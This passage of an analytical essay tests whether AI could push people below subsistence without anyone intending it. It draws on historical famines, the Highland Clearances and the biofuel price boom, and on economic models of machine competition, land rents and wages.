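The searches were an imperfect test, but a hoard large enough to turn plenty into famine would have been hard to hide from so many searchers and would still have been there when the famine was at its worst. In Sen's account, people withheld rice from December 1942 onward, and some of it could have been sold or eaten by June. The minister in charge, H. S. Suhrawardy, also claimed that people had moved stocks into the jungle.

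Ó Gráda concludes that there was a real shortfall, but that nobody can now establish its size. One rice merchant put it at a million tons, roughly a tenth of what Bengal needed in a year. Ó Gráda thinks the province could have coped with such a gap in peacetime, and calls the famine "the product of wartime priorities."

### Losing land before losing food

About 23 percent of families sold or mortgaged some or all of their rice land in 1943. Many had little left to sell by then. Paul (2024) argues in *1930-1943* that Bengal's small farmers were already losing their land in the 1930s. The Great Depression left them in debt, land prices halved, and families who sold their land to pay creditors often became sharecroppers on harsh terms.

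Paul compared different parts of Bengal and found that the famine tended to be worse where more families had sold land in distress during the 1930s. The association was stronger where sharecroppers had also come into conflict with landlords. This is a correlation from patchy records, and poor soil or heavy debt could have caused both the land sales and the later hunger. Still, it fits earlier work by Mahalanobis and his colleagues, who found that almost two-thirds of the people made destitute by the famine had been in desperate straits before it began.

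So the war boom hit people whose endowments had been shrinking for more than a decade. A peasant who had sold his plot in 1935, for example, had to buy rice at 1943 prices.

### Who decided what

Governments made several of the decisions that turned a poor harvest into a famine. In May 1942, fearing a Japanese landing, the authorities took surplus rice out of coastal districts and, in much of the river country, removed boats that could carry more than ten people. The rice came to about 40,000 tons, less than half a percent of the year's supply, and officials later sold most of it within Bengal. Removing the boats did more damage, because fishermen lost their living and rice became harder to move by water. This military order would have harmed the fishermen even if no other buyers could have paid more for rice.

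During 1942 India's provinces also banned exports of grain, with the central government's consent. In June 1943 a maund of rice cost about 30 rupees at one market in Bengal, 18 in neighboring Bihar and 6 in Sind, in the far west of India. Traders who were free to export would have carried rice to where the price was higher, as they had in many earlier famines. The central plan was for Bengal to receive 370,000 tons from the rest of India in a year, but Ó Gráda reports that only 44,000 arrived in the first seven months. The government allowed free trade in eastern India in May 1943 but ended this in July, when prices in the neighboring provinces had reached their legal limits. So Bengal starved partly because the law stopped its buyers from outbidding people elsewhere.

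Calcutta got priority for food because its factories made more than half of India's war goods. From August 1942, employers and the government ran schemes that guaranteed food to more than a million workers and their dependants. In December the government seized rice from mills and warehouses around the city. In March 1943 it lifted controls on the wholesale price and sent agents to buy rice in the districts at market prices. Sen links these purchases to very sharp rises in rural prices, and in Birbhum the price of rice tripled between February and May.

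This was the part of the famine that most resembled outbidding. The state, which had far more money than any laborer, was buying rice for workers it considered essential. The amounts were modest. According to the figures in *Professor Sen's explanations examined*, rice arrivals in Calcutta rose from 32,000 tons in the first quarter of 1943 to 89,000 in the second, which mostly brought the city's supply back to normal. But so little rice was for sale in the countryside by then that even modest purchases could raise the price.

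The British government in London made the decision about ships. In January 1943 it met only a small part of India's request for 600,000 tons of wheat. That same month the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, was pressing Bengal to send rice to Ceylon, "even if Bengal itself went short." Paul cites the writer Madhusree Mukerjee, who blames Winston Churchill's decision that month to move 60 percent of the merchant ships in the Indian Ocean out of the region. In July the war cabinet offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat. In September it refused to divert ships to carry more grain, despite warnings from Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, and from the commander of British forces there.

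Neither Sen nor Ó Gráda describes a plan to starve Bengalis. The war cabinet justified its July decision by blaming the shortage on hoarding, as officials in Delhi and Calcutta had for months. By September, after the warnings, ignorance was a poor excuse. In a diary entry that Ó Gráda quotes, Amery allowed that, for the war effort at least, Churchill might be right to worry less about starving "under-fed Bengalis" than about "sturdy Greeks." Newsinger's *The Famished Raj* praises the historian Janam Mukherjee for tracing the famine to orders from the war cabinet, but even Mukherjee sets out to study "structures of influence and indifference." Indifference describes the shipping decisions, but not a factory worker who bought more rice for his children and could not have known how his purchase affected the price in a distant village.

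Bowbrick argues that officials failed to bring in more rice because they believed, as Sen later did, that there was enough and that inflation and speculation were keeping it from people. Sen argues that the officials were roughly right about the total but wrongly believed that people could not starve as long as it was adequate. Both accounts fit the record. Their practical advice overlaps, because Sen also argues that, whatever caused the famine, ending it requires a large public stock of food.

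### What outbidding can explain

The evidence from Bengal is strongest for links 3 and 4 of the argument about AI (prices rise and incomes do not keep up). By August 1943 rice in Birbhum cost more than five times as much as in December 1941, while a laborer's daily wage had risen by only about two-thirds. People who had to buy their food suffered far more than those who grew it. Link 5 (no transfer or rule fills the gap) also held for most of 1943. The government never declared a famine, which would have obliged it to provide relief and paid work. The governor said this was because it did not have enough food to supply the rations.

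The evidence for link 1 is weaker. War spending raised demand and probably explains part of the price rise before the cyclone, but no group of buyers could have eaten enough extra rice to starve millions of others. Bengal differs most from a pure boom famine at link 2, because supply probably fell rather than just failing to keep up with a rush of new buyers. Export bans and a lack of ships kept it from recovering.

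Bowbrick accepts that the market determined who died, but denies that it increased the number of deaths. He would be right only if the shortage was so severe that equal shares would have killed as many people. With a shortfall of a million tons, equal shares would have left everyone with about nine-tenths of a normal diet. This would have been dangerous in a province where people already had barely enough to eat, but much less dangerous than a laborer's pay buying only a quarter as much rice as before. Outbidding was therefore one of several causes of the famine. It did not create the shortage, but it determined who went without food and probably made the shortage much deadlier.

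Bowbrick's argument against a larger role for outbidding in Bengal depends on the limit to how much people can eat. That limit does not apply to a company's purchases of electricity or land. The famine therefore does not prove that growing demand can deprive people of a necessity when supply has not fallen, but Bowbrick's argument does not rule this out.

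## Have other people been priced out of food or land without anyone intending it?

The Bengal case does not settle whether growing demand alone can deprive people of a necessity. Five other cases provide further evidence. Three are famines, one concerns land, and in the last, people who needed grain for food competed with buyers who wanted it for motor fuel.

| Case | Who lost access, and to what | Rival buyer | Supply | Deliberate decisions |
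|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1845–50 | Laborers and smallholders, to food and then land | English consumers, livestock farmers | Potato crop collapsed | Evictions, harsh limits on relief |
| Wollo, 1973 | Herders and farmers, to food | A few buyers in other provinces | Fell in Wollo, hardly at all in Ethiopia | Government played down the famine |
| Bangladesh, 1974 | Rural laborers, to rice | Traders expecting a shortage | Roughly normal | United States cut food aid |
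| Scottish Highlands, about 1780–1855 | Tenants, to land | Sheep farmers | Fixed | Landlords evicted tenants |
| World grain, 2007–08 | Poor households, to affordable food | Makers of ethanol and biodiesel | Grew more slowly than demand | Fuel mandates, subsidies, export bans |

### Ireland in the 1840s

Blight, a plant disease, ruined part of Ireland's potato crop in 1845 and most of it in 1846. The famine that followed killed about an eighth of the population. *Making Famine History* (Ó Gráda, 2007) suggests that there might have been no famine if the blight had not struck twice in a row. Most of the victims ate potatoes they had grown themselves, so this was mainly a direct entitlement failure, in which people lose the food they grow rather than being outbid for it.

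But Ireland went on exporting other food. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze wrote that the greater purchasing power of English consumers drew food out of the country, "with ship after ship sailing down the river Shannon." The economic history blogger pseudoerasmus, in *Markets & Famine*, objects that Ireland mostly exported expensive grains, wheat and oats, and used the proceeds to import cheap maize. If a ton of wheat sells for the price of two tons of maize, a country that trades wheat for maize ends up with more to eat.

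The objection is sound for Ireland as a whole, although pseudoerasmus concedes that the maize came too late. It holds less well for the people who starved, because the money from the wheat went to its owners, and a laborer who had lost his potatoes still had to pay for maize. Irish grain markets seem to have worked about as well as in ordinary years, but that did little for people who had nothing to sell. Ó Gráda finds that prices in different towns kept moving together, and no sign that traders held back unusual amounts of grain.

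Other users' demands did more damage when they were for land. An 1847 law denied public relief to any family that held more than a quarter of an acre, so many people had to give up their land (an endowment) to get relief (a transfer). Landlords had two reasons to evict their smallest tenants: they had to pay the local poor tax on those holdings, and livestock often earned them more. The police recorded almost 250,000 people as permanently evicted between 1849 and 1854. Nobody planned the blight, but Parliament wrote the relief rule and landlords ordered the evictions.

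### Wollo in 1973

The main rains failed in northeastern Ethiopia in mid-1972, and the spring rains failed early the next year. At least 100,000 people died, many of them in Wollo province. To see whether Ethiopia as a whole was short of food, Sen used a government survey in which 65 percent of districts reported a normal harvest, 14 percent a better one and 21 percent a worse one. Even assuming that the worst-hit districts had grown nothing, he calculated that national output was only about 7 percent below normal.

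One explanation for why food didn't reach Wollo is bad roads. Sen replies that the country's main north–south highway ran through the worst-affected area, where starving people were stopping cars to beg for food. He also argues that if buyers had wanted food that trucks couldn't deliver, its price would have soared. Food prices hardly rose in Dessie, the provincial capital. De Waal (2017), in *The end of famine?*, nevertheless lists Wollo as a famine made worse by inaccessible markets. Both may be right, since prices in a town on the highway are weak evidence about conditions in villages several days' walk away.

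The Afar, who herd animals in the lowlands, were among the first to go hungry. Most people in the relief camps came from farming families. As crops failed, farmers sent away their servants and dependants, and women who carried water for a living lost work because their customers' relatives began carrying it instead. These people went hungry because they had lost their incomes. Some food left for Addis Ababa and Asmara, but Sen thinks the amounts were small, so competition from buyers in those cities explains little of the famine.

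In the years before the drought, the Afar lost some of their dry-season grazing along the Awash River to cotton and sugar plantations. This resembled being outbid, except that the herders never had a chance to bid, because they held the land by custom, which gave them little protection against a government concession. The imperial government played down the famine in its early stages, and in March 1973 police turned back some 1,500 farmers who were marching to the capital for help.

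### Bangladesh in 1974

Bangladesh suffered a famine in 1974, even though it had more food per head that year than in the years around it. The official death toll is 26,000, but some estimates exceed a million. Floods that summer destroyed crops and left many farm laborers without work. The economist Martin Ravallion, whose study Ó Gráda summarizes, found that merchants had expected a much smaller harvest than the normal one that came in, and that their mistake drove the price of rice up sharply. He judged the deaths to be "in no small measure, the effect of a speculative crisis."

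A trader who expects rice to be scarce in December will buy it in September, or refuse to sell what he has, which raises the price immediately. If he is right about December, he does some good, because people eat a little less early on and have more when the shortage comes. If he is wrong, he has, without necessarily wishing anyone harm, taken rice from people who needed it and saved it for a shortage that never arrives. In this case the rival buyer was a trader betting on a future shortage, and laborers on fixed wages needed food before he could discover his mistake.

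Of the three famines, this one comes closest to an entitlement failure without a food shortage, but it also depended on politics. Bangladesh had recently emerged from a war of independence, and Ravallion found serious obstacles to trade between Dhaka and the districts that supplied it. Ó Gráda shows that regional differences in rice prices widened sharply in late 1974 and early 1975, which suggests that traders could not easily move rice to where prices were highest. After Bangladesh sold jute goods to Cuba, the United States cut the food aid that the public ration system relied on, a cut de Waal calls punitive.

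### The Highland Clearances

From the late eighteenth century to the 1850s, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted many thousands of tenants and let the land to sheep farmers. The tenants grew oats and potatoes and kept cattle. Most had no lease, or only a short one, although many believed that generations of service to a clan chief gave them a right to stay. As the textile industry's demand for wool grew, sheep farmers could offer far more rent than the tenants could. The two groups were competing for a fixed factor, since the supply of Highland land could not grow to meet demand.

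The Clearances resemble the fear about AI more closely than any of the famines do. The incoming sheep farmers wanted the land for a product sold far away, and they had no quarrel with the tenants. But the evictions still required a deliberate decision. When a sheep farmer outbid a Highland village, the landlord had to choose the higher rent and send someone to empty the houses, whereas someone who buys the last sack of grain in a market may never learn who went without it. Patrick Sellar, who managed removals on the Sutherland estate and had leased a sheep farm there himself, was tried in 1816 over deaths during the evictions and acquitted by the jury.

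The Highland landowners wanted rent, and some believed they were improving the region. The Sutherland estate moved many families to small plots on the coast, where it expected them to live by fishing. Historians disagree about how many people would have left anyway as the population grew. But the owners intended the evictions, and the law allowed them.

Losing good land made people more dependent on potatoes grown on tiny plots and on wages from work such as burning seaweed for its minerals, a trade that collapsed after the Napoleonic Wars. When blight reached the Highlands in 1846, relief from charities, the government and some landlords kept deaths far below the Irish level. Many survivors then lost their plots too, as landlords cleared more land and paid tenants to emigrate.

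### Grain for engines

Demand for grain as fuel isn't limited by how much people can eat, as war workers' demand for rice was in Bengal. According to *A Note on Rising Food Prices* (Mitchell 2008), a study for the World Bank, distillers turned about 86 million tons of maize into ethanol in 2007, or 11 percent of the world's crop. That maize contained enough energy to give more than 400 million people 2,000 calories a day for a year, although distillers recovered 30 percent of each kernel as animal feed.

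World prices of traded food rose by 130 percent between January 2002 and June 2008, though harvests had not collapsed. World grain production fell by 1.3 percent in 2006 and rose by 4.7 percent in 2007. Drought in Australia and poor crops in Europe and Ukraine cut exports, but larger shipments from other countries more than made up for this in 2007. Ethanol producers used 70 percent of the increase in world maize production between 2004 and 2007. Mitchell found that people in China and India did not cause the rise in grain prices, since world consumption of wheat and rice was growing more slowly than in the late 1990s.

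The pressure spread from maize to crops that were not being used for fuel. American farmers planted 23 percent more maize in 2007 and 16 percent less soy, and the price of soybeans rose by 75 percent in a year. In Europe and other wheat-exporting regions, farmers planted rapeseed and sunflowers, partly for biodiesel, on land that could have grown wheat. World wheat stocks fell by almost half between 2001 and 2007. Mitchell calculated that if that land had grown wheat, stocks in 2007 would have been almost as large as in 2001.

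The price of rice almost tripled between January and April 2008, even though rice is not a biofuel crop and its production and stocks hardly changed. Mitchell attributes most of this increase to the earlier jump in wheat prices, which alarmed governments. Several countries, including India and Vietnam, restricted rice exports to protect their own consumers, while importing countries hurried to buy more. American demand for maize ethanol could therefore be part of the reason a family in an importing country paid more for rice.

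Brazil is an exception. It turned about half of its sugar cane into ethanol, but growers planted so much more cane that sugar exports still nearly tripled between 2000 and 2007. Sugar prices rose little, except during a drought. Using a crop to fuel machines need not make food expensive if supply can keep up, which is link 2 of the argument about AI.

### How much did ethanol raise prices?

Mitchell concluded that biofuels and their knock-on effects caused 70 to 75 percent of the rise in food prices. His figure drew public attention when *The Guardian* reported a leaked draft. The consultant Urbanchuk (2008) attacked it that same July in *Critique of World Bank Working Paper*, which the American ethanol industry's trade association published.

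Mitchell's paper also lists estimates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the economist Keith Collins, a team led by Mark Rosegrant and the White House Council of Economic Advisers. *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities* (Roberts and Schlenker, 2013) is a later study and one of the most careful. The results look very inconsistent, partly because they measure different things.

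| Estimate | Price measured | Effect of biofuels |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | World food prices, 2002–08 | 70–75 percent of the rise |
| IMF | Maize and soybeans | 70 percent of the rise in maize, 40 percent in soybeans |
| Collins | Maize, 2006–08 | About 60 percent of the rise |
| Rosegrant's team | Cereals, long-run effect of growth in 2000–07 | Prices 30 percent higher |
| Roberts and Schlenker | Maize, wheat, rice and soybeans | Prices 20–30 percent higher |
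| Council of Economic Advisers | Retail food, over 12 months | Prices about 3 percent higher |

The smallest figure is for retail food. Grain is a small part of what an American shopper pays for bread or meat, so even a large jump in the price of maize barely raises the bill. The council also counted only the effects of maize. Its 3 percent could be right for supermarkets and still be a poor guide to what happens to a family that buys unprocessed grain.

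If biofuels accounted for 70 to 75 percent of the 130 percent rise in food prices, as Mitchell estimated, food in June 2008 cost about 65 to 74 percent more than it would have without them. That is more than twice the 20 to 30 percent increase that Roberts and Schlenker found.

Much of the gap comes from differences in method. Mitchell estimated that higher energy costs and a weaker dollar had together raised prices by 35 to 40 percentage points, and he attributed most of the remaining increase to biofuels. He counted panic buying, speculation and export bans as consequences of biofuels because he saw them as responses to rising prices. He called his approach "ad hoc" and noted that it captured short-term effects that economic models miss. However, overlooking or underestimating any other cause of the increase would make the share he assigned to biofuels too large.

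Roberts and Schlenker instead asked how strongly farmers and consumers respond to prices. They used changes in the weather, which move harvests for reasons unrelated to demand, to estimate the responses. Their result follows from a simple approximation:

rise in price ≈ share of crops diverted to fuel ÷ (response of supply + response of demand)

The American ethanol mandate required about 5 percent of the calories in the world's four main crops. Suppose a 1 percent rise in price leads farmers to grow 0.1 percent more and consumers to use 0.05 percent less, which is close to what Roberts and Schlenker found. The price must then rise by about 33 percent (5 ÷ 0.15) to balance the market. If a third of the calories return as animal feed, the rise is about 22 percent. If farmers and consumers also responded three times as strongly, it would be about 7 percent. Much of the disagreement between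 models comes from using different values for these two responses.

Grain prices fell steeply in the second half of 2008 while American ethanol production kept growing, which counts against the higher estimate. The financial crisis also reduced demand, so the fall does not prove that biofuels were unimportant. But it suggests that much of the peak was temporary and that ethanol alone raised prices by closer to 20 or 30 percent. That is still a large increase for households that spent, on average, half their income on food.

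### Who wanted the fuel, and who went hungry?

Governments created part of the biofuel demand that competed with food for crops. The United States paid fuel blenders 51 cents per gallon of ethanol and put a 54-cent tariff on imports, which kept out cheaper Brazilian ethanol. In 2005 Congress required 7.5 billion gallons of renewable fuel a year by 2012, and in 2007 it raised the target for maize ethanol to 15 billion. The European Union aimed to replace 5.75 percent of its transport fuel with biofuels by 2010. Governments meant these policies to help farmers, reduce oil imports and cut emissions, not to make food more expensive for poor people.

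Refiners would have bought some of this ethanol even without a mandate. American distillers produced about 6.5 billion gallons in 2007, when the law required only 4.7 billion gallons of renewable fuel. Oil was expensive, and refiners needed a replacement for a gasoline additive that had polluted drinking water. But the subsidy and the expectation of higher mandates also encouraged companies to build distilleries.

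Much less is certain about hunger than about prices. In 2009 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that more than one billion people were hungry. It changed its method in 2012, and most of the apparent increase disappeared. The economist Derek Headey used surveys that asked people whether they had struggled to afford food, and found that the number who had struggled worldwide probably fell between 2005 and 2008. Incomes in India and China were growing quickly, and their governments had kept domestic grain prices down. But in many African and Latin American countries, more people reported trouble affording food.

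De Waal writes that the price rise of 2007 and 2008 caused much hardship but no famine. He thinks a second peak in 2011 contributed to famine only in Somalia, where war and the obstruction of aid caused much of the harm. The ethanol boom is therefore good evidence that machines can compete with people for food and raise its price worldwide, but much weaker evidence that such competition can cause mass starvation by itself.

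### Does it take a villain?

Ó Gráda finds little evidence for "pure" entitlement famines, in which the food supply does not fall. Even the Soviet famine of 1932–33 and the Chinese famine of 1959–61, which people usually blame on government policy, involved serious harvest failures. He adds that if a famine only redistributes food, we should be able to identify who gained.

In *The Ripple that Drowns?*, Ó Gráda (2007) uses a trade model to make this more precise. If a famine comes purely from redistribution, people who grow food should profit from its higher price, and workers should move into farming. If the harvest has failed, growers should suffer along with laborers. He concludes that Bengal looks more like a harvest failure, because many landholders there became destitute. The evidence against pure redistribution is even clearer in Wollo, where herders and farmers were among the first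 victims. The ethanol boom did not produce a famine, but it is the clearest case of outbidding for food, since maize growers earned more and planted more while buyers of food paid more.

Distribution still matters when food is short. Ó Gráda cites Michael Ellman's study of the Soviet famine of 1946–47, which followed a harvest one-sixth smaller than the already poor one of 1945. Ellman argued that the government could have prevented all or most of the 1.2 million deaths by taking less grain from farmers and stopping exports.

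De Waal's count addresses malice more directly. He examined 61 famines and episodes of forced starvation since 1870 that each killed at least 100,000 people, and just over 100 million in total. He sorted them into four categories:

1. Authorities used hunger to exterminate a group.
2. Authorities pursued some other political or military goal even though they could foresee, or already see, that people would starve.
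3. Authorities were indifferent and did little or nothing to relieve the hunger.
4. Authorities lacked the capacity to help.

About two-thirds of both the famines and the deaths fall into the first two categories, mostly the second. De Waal considers famines of the fourth kind extremely rare over the last century. In the World Peace Foundation's *Who is the World’s Greatest Famine Criminal?*, which draws on a newer tally, he blames five rulers for deliberately causing famines that killed 53 million people, almost 40 percent of all famine deaths since 1870. Mao Zedong accounts for more of these deaths than the other four together.

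These figures depend on judgments about responsibility. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Drivers and Triggers of Famine* explains that researchers coded the causes of each famine from the academic literature. If historians of twentieth-century famines have paid too much attention to rulers and too little to harvests, as Ó Gráda suspects, the figures will share that bias. De Waal also includes prisoners whom armies starved on purpose, which raises the political share.

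Counting deaths also misses unintended crises that never became deadly. Our World in Data notes that when a poor harvest is the main problem, as in Niger in 2005, relief usually prevents a large rise in deaths. Today's deadliest famines tend to occur where war or abuse of power stops food from arriving. Unintended losses of access to food may therefore be common but cause few famine deaths, because others provide relief.

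The premise that no malicious actor is needed holds only in a weaker form. Malice was unnecessary in Bangladesh's rice markets and in the ethanol boom, and most of the people in de Waal's second category need not have wanted anyone to starve. But most mass starvation has involved authorities who knew what was happening and carried on, and nearly all the rest has involved authorities who did little to stop it. An AI-driven loss of access would probably become deadly only if authorities failed in the same way at link 5 (no transfer or rule fills the gap), however it began.

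De Waal's count is less informative about losses that do not kill on a large scale. The Highland Clearances and the ethanol boom fit the pattern of outbidding best, but neither would qualify for his list of famines.

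## Could competition from machines push wages below the cost of living?

In the historical cases, employers still needed human workers, even when they paid too little to live on. Link 4 of the AI argument (human incomes do not rise to match) becomes easier to believe if machines can do the same work for less. Economists have modeled that situation, and their results depend heavily on whether machines and people need the same scarce resources.

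### When machines support people and when they crowd them out

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and machines alike. Both do work, and both use up resources to keep going and to multiply. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," as he puts it in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*. In the simplest version of his model, output is

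Y = T^α × E^(1−α)

Here T is a fixed factor such as land or energy, E is the total work that people and machines do, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of T. Employers care only about the total E, so people and machines are perfect substitutes.

Suppose that people own everything and want the economy to support as many people as possible. Korinek finds that machines are then worth running if

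(1 − α) × (machine's work ÷ machine's upkeep) > person's work ÷ person's upkeep

With α at 0.3, a machine must do at least 1.43 times as much work as a person for the same upkeep, or it will use up more than it adds. This is because an extra worker on crowded land adds only 70 percent of what the average worker produces. Running a machine below this threshold means feeding fewer people, while a machine above it produces a surplus, so the same land can support more people than it could without machines. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, a second set of slides by Korinek (2018), calls the first case competition over resources and the second symbiosis.

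The surplus helps people only if they receive it. If it goes toward building more machines instead, the economy can carry on without human customers, since machines can produce goods solely for other machines. Suppose that owners keep adding machines as long as a new one earns more than its upkeep. The last machine then earns exactly its upkeep, and employers pay people in proportion to the work they do:

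human wage = machine's upkeep × (person's work ÷ machine's work)

If a machine does ten times a person's work and costs half as much to run as a person needs to live on, competition pushes the person's wage down to a twentieth of what they need. Improving the machines this way lets them support more people, but it also makes it harder for anyone to live from work alone.

Korinek concludes that, as machines keep improving, wages and the human population both shrink toward zero, with three exceptions. People survive if they keep the rents from the fixed factors, if machines have no use for the fixed factors that human consumption requires, or if machines depend on something that only people can make. The first exception depends on ownership and politics, and the other two mostly on technology.

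### Why a fixed factor makes wages worse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models gradual automation, in which machines can do every task below a level of complexity that rises over time. In the model, as long as there are enough machines to do these tasks, people work only on the tasks that machines can't do, and wages stay high. If automation advances faster than investment in machines, there are too many workers for the remaining human tasks. Some then have to compete directly with machines, and the wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

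Without a fixed factor, investment can outpace automation. In a simulation where machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages rise forever. Korinek and Suh then add a fixed factor, such as minerals, that receives 10 percent of output. Machines still take over a constant fraction of tasks each year, but wages now peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years workers have to compete with machines directly. Each extra machine has fewer minerals to work with and so earns less, until investment stops while automation continues.

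In Korinek and Suh's model, a worker in the long run earns the same as the machine that could do the job, which is just enough to cover the machine's wear and the return that savers require. Their simulations set these at 10 and 4 percent of the machine's value a year. At those rates, a worker whose replacement costs $100,000 would earn $14,000 a year, and one whose replacement costs $10,000 would earn $1,400. The model alone doesn't determine which figure is closer to the truth.

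In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell makes a related criticism of their separate result that wages would settle at a low level even without a fixed factor. He argues that this level comes from an arbitrary choice about how to extend today's economy to one with perfect substitution, and that an equally reasonable choice would give a different wage.

Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, roughly estimates how low competition from AI could push wages. If AI agents can do a task as well as people, competition caps the human wage for that task at the cost of the computing power an agent would need. Zhu assumes that a leading AI model needs one hour on an H100, a chip used for AI, to do an hour of skilled work, and that the chip rents for $2 an hour, so the wage is capped at $2 an hour. A small model that needs a twentieth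 as much computing power would lower the cap to 10 cents an hour, and other assumptions give caps from 5 cents to $10.

These figures use prices from 2024 and 2025 and illustrate the cap rather than estimate actual wages. They apply only to tasks where agents are good substitutes for people. People can also move to other work. But the figures make it plausible that the cap could fall below the cost of living in a rich country without any shortage of land.

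### Barnett's two time horizons

Barnett's argument that wages could fall below subsistence relies on different bottlenecks in the short and long run. In the short run, artificial general intelligence (AGI) could multiply much faster than the factories and railroads that make workers productive. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American rail network would be a huge job. Ordinary capital would then limit production the way land does. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) contains a model of this form, in which each additional unit of AI capital lowers both the return on AI capital and the human wage.

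But AGIs could also build railroads and speed up research, so Barnett thinks wages may well rise for many years. He is pessimistic about wages in the long run because of physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When innovation slows, land and energy will hold the economy back, as land did before the Industrial Revolution.

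In earlier centuries, subsistence set a floor under wages. When wages fell below it, people died, labor became scarcer and wages recovered. AGIs would remove that floor because they could keep working for pay too low to feed a person.

Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He did not derive these numbers from a model. Because he believes the limits to innovation are still far off, the 20-year figure depends on the weaker argument about factories and railroads. He doesn't predict mass starvation, because people could live on investments, government support or charity.

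### A hundred times the workers on the same land

Suppose an economy's output is Y = A × L^0.7 × T^0.3, where A is the level of technology, L is human and machine labor combined, and T is land. The wage is the output one more worker adds, 0.7 × Y/L, and the rent on a unit of land is 0.3 × Y/T.

If machines raise L 100-fold while A stays the same, output grows about 25-fold. The wage falls to about 25 percent of its old level and land rent rises about 25-fold, so a day's work buys a hundredth as much land. Now let technology improve about fourfold as well. The wage returns to its old level in terms of general goods, but land rent is 100 times higher than at the start, and a day's work still buys only a hundredth as much land. Dividing the wage by the rent shows why:

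wage ÷ rent = (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (T ÷ L)

A general improvement in technology (a higher A) raises wages and rents by the same proportion, so an hour's wages still rent the same amount of land.

Whether people can still live on their wages then depends on how much land their necessities require. Suppose a worker earns 10 coins a day and needs a basket that costs 5, with 4.5 going to general goods and 0.5 to land for food and housing. The last column of the table shows the ratio from Sen's test. If it drops below 1, the worker suffers an entitlement failure unless he has other income.

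| Case | Wage | Land rent (start = 1) | Cost of basket | Wage ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 times the labor | 2.5 | 25 | 17.1 | 0.15 |
| 100 times the labor, technology 4 times better | 10 | 100 | 54.5 | 0.18 |
| 100 times the labor, technology 40 times better | 100 | 1,000 | 504.5 | 0.2 |
| 100 times the labor, technology 4 times better, basket needs a tenth of the land | 10 | 100 | 9.5 | 1.05 |

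With technology 40 times better, the worker could buy ten times as many general goods as at the start, but he still couldn't afford to eat. He could survive if food and housing used nine-tenths less land. Even with unlimited improvements in A, a worker who starts out earning twice the cost of living stays above it only if land makes up no more than 2 percent of the basket at the start.

In the example, land receives 30 percent of all income, which is a high share. Trammell thinks natural resources are only a weak drag at present, because a small share of output pays for them. If land's share is 10 percent, the figure Korinek and Suh use, a hundredfold rise in labor cuts the wage by 37 percent instead of 75, and a modest improvement in technology makes up the loss. But a day's work still buys only a hundredth as much land as before. Trammell's point is therefore much more reassuring about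 wages measured in general goods than about access to land.

The share of land that workers can afford to rent equals total wages divided by total land rent. If wages make up 60 percent of all income and land rent 5 percent, workers could rent all the land twelve times over. If wages fall to 1 percent of income and land rent stays at 5 percent, they could rent only a fifth of it, however rich the economy has become. A fifth of the land might still grow plenty of food for everyone, depending on how well people farm it.

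Land's share can also shrink. Korinek (2024) notes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that land was far more valuable relative to other inputs before the Industrial Revolution than it is now. Two centuries of growth have so far made people less dependent on land, even though there is less of it per person.

### Does scarcity also protect workers?

Expensive energy would raise both the cost of running machines and the cost of living. Zhu argues that limited supplies of chips, electricity, water and land prevent computing from becoming free, which keeps the cap on wages above zero. If the price of computing doubled, the cap would double.

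Which effect is stronger depends on whether people or machines need more of the scarce resource. If land rents rose so high that they made up nearly the whole cost of both running machines and feeding people, a person could live from work only if a machine doing the same job needed at least as much land as the person did.

A rough calculation suggests that the chip would need less land than the person. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so on Zhu's assumption an eight-hour working day takes about 5.6 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A day's food, at 2,000 calories, contains about 2.3 kilowatt-hours. But a solar panel turns roughly a fifth of the sunlight that hits it into electricity, while crops store perhaps a hundredth. The chip's working day would therefore need about an eighth as much sunlit land as the person's food, and the person also needs land for a home.

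This comparison leaves out cooling, and it describes an extreme case, since land is a small part of the cost of computing today. Still, it supports Barnett's view that an AGI could work for less than it costs to keep a person alive. It also suggests that the argument might fail because machines and farmers may not need the same land, which is one of Korinek's three exceptions. Solar panels, for example, can be installed in deserts where wheat won't grow.

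### Comparative advantage and its limits

Many economists reply that people will always have something worth selling. Suppose that a machine does ten times as much cleaning per hour as a person and a hundred times as much research. The machine is better at both, but it gives up a lot of research for every hour it spends cleaning. The person gives up less research to do the same cleaning, and so has a *comparative advantage* in cleaning. Both sides gain if the person cleans and the machine does research.

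How much a person earns depends on whether owners can add more machines. Suppose an hour of human cleaning frees a tenth of a machine-hour. If the number of machines cannot grow and an hour of machine research is worth $500, the cleaning is worth up to $50. If anyone can rent another machine for $2 an hour, it is worth at most 20 cents. There are still gains from trade at that wage, but the person cannot live on it. The post *What about the horses* argues that economists go wrong here by treating the number of machines as fixed, an assumption that makes sense for human workers in the short run.

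Korinek makes the same reply using horses, which kept their comparative advantage after the combustion engine arrived but lost most of their economic value. Barnett adds that there is always a job for people who will accept any wage, however low. Under the principle of comparative advantage, trade makes both sides better off than they would be without it, but people who would starve without trade could be better off with it and still go hungry.

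*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) offers a better argument for optimism. If a group of workers set up a zone without AGI and produced as they did before, they could earn their old wages there, so workers as a whole cannot earn less in the AGI economy. On this reasoning, average wages rise, although some people's skills lose value and labor's share of income falls toward zero.

Restrepo acknowledges that the argument requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce resources. If the economy also needs land, people in the zone have to compete for it with the AGI economy outside. In Sen's terms, the zone gives people trade-independent security only if they already own enough land to live on. A laborer who rents a room and buys his food does not have that security.

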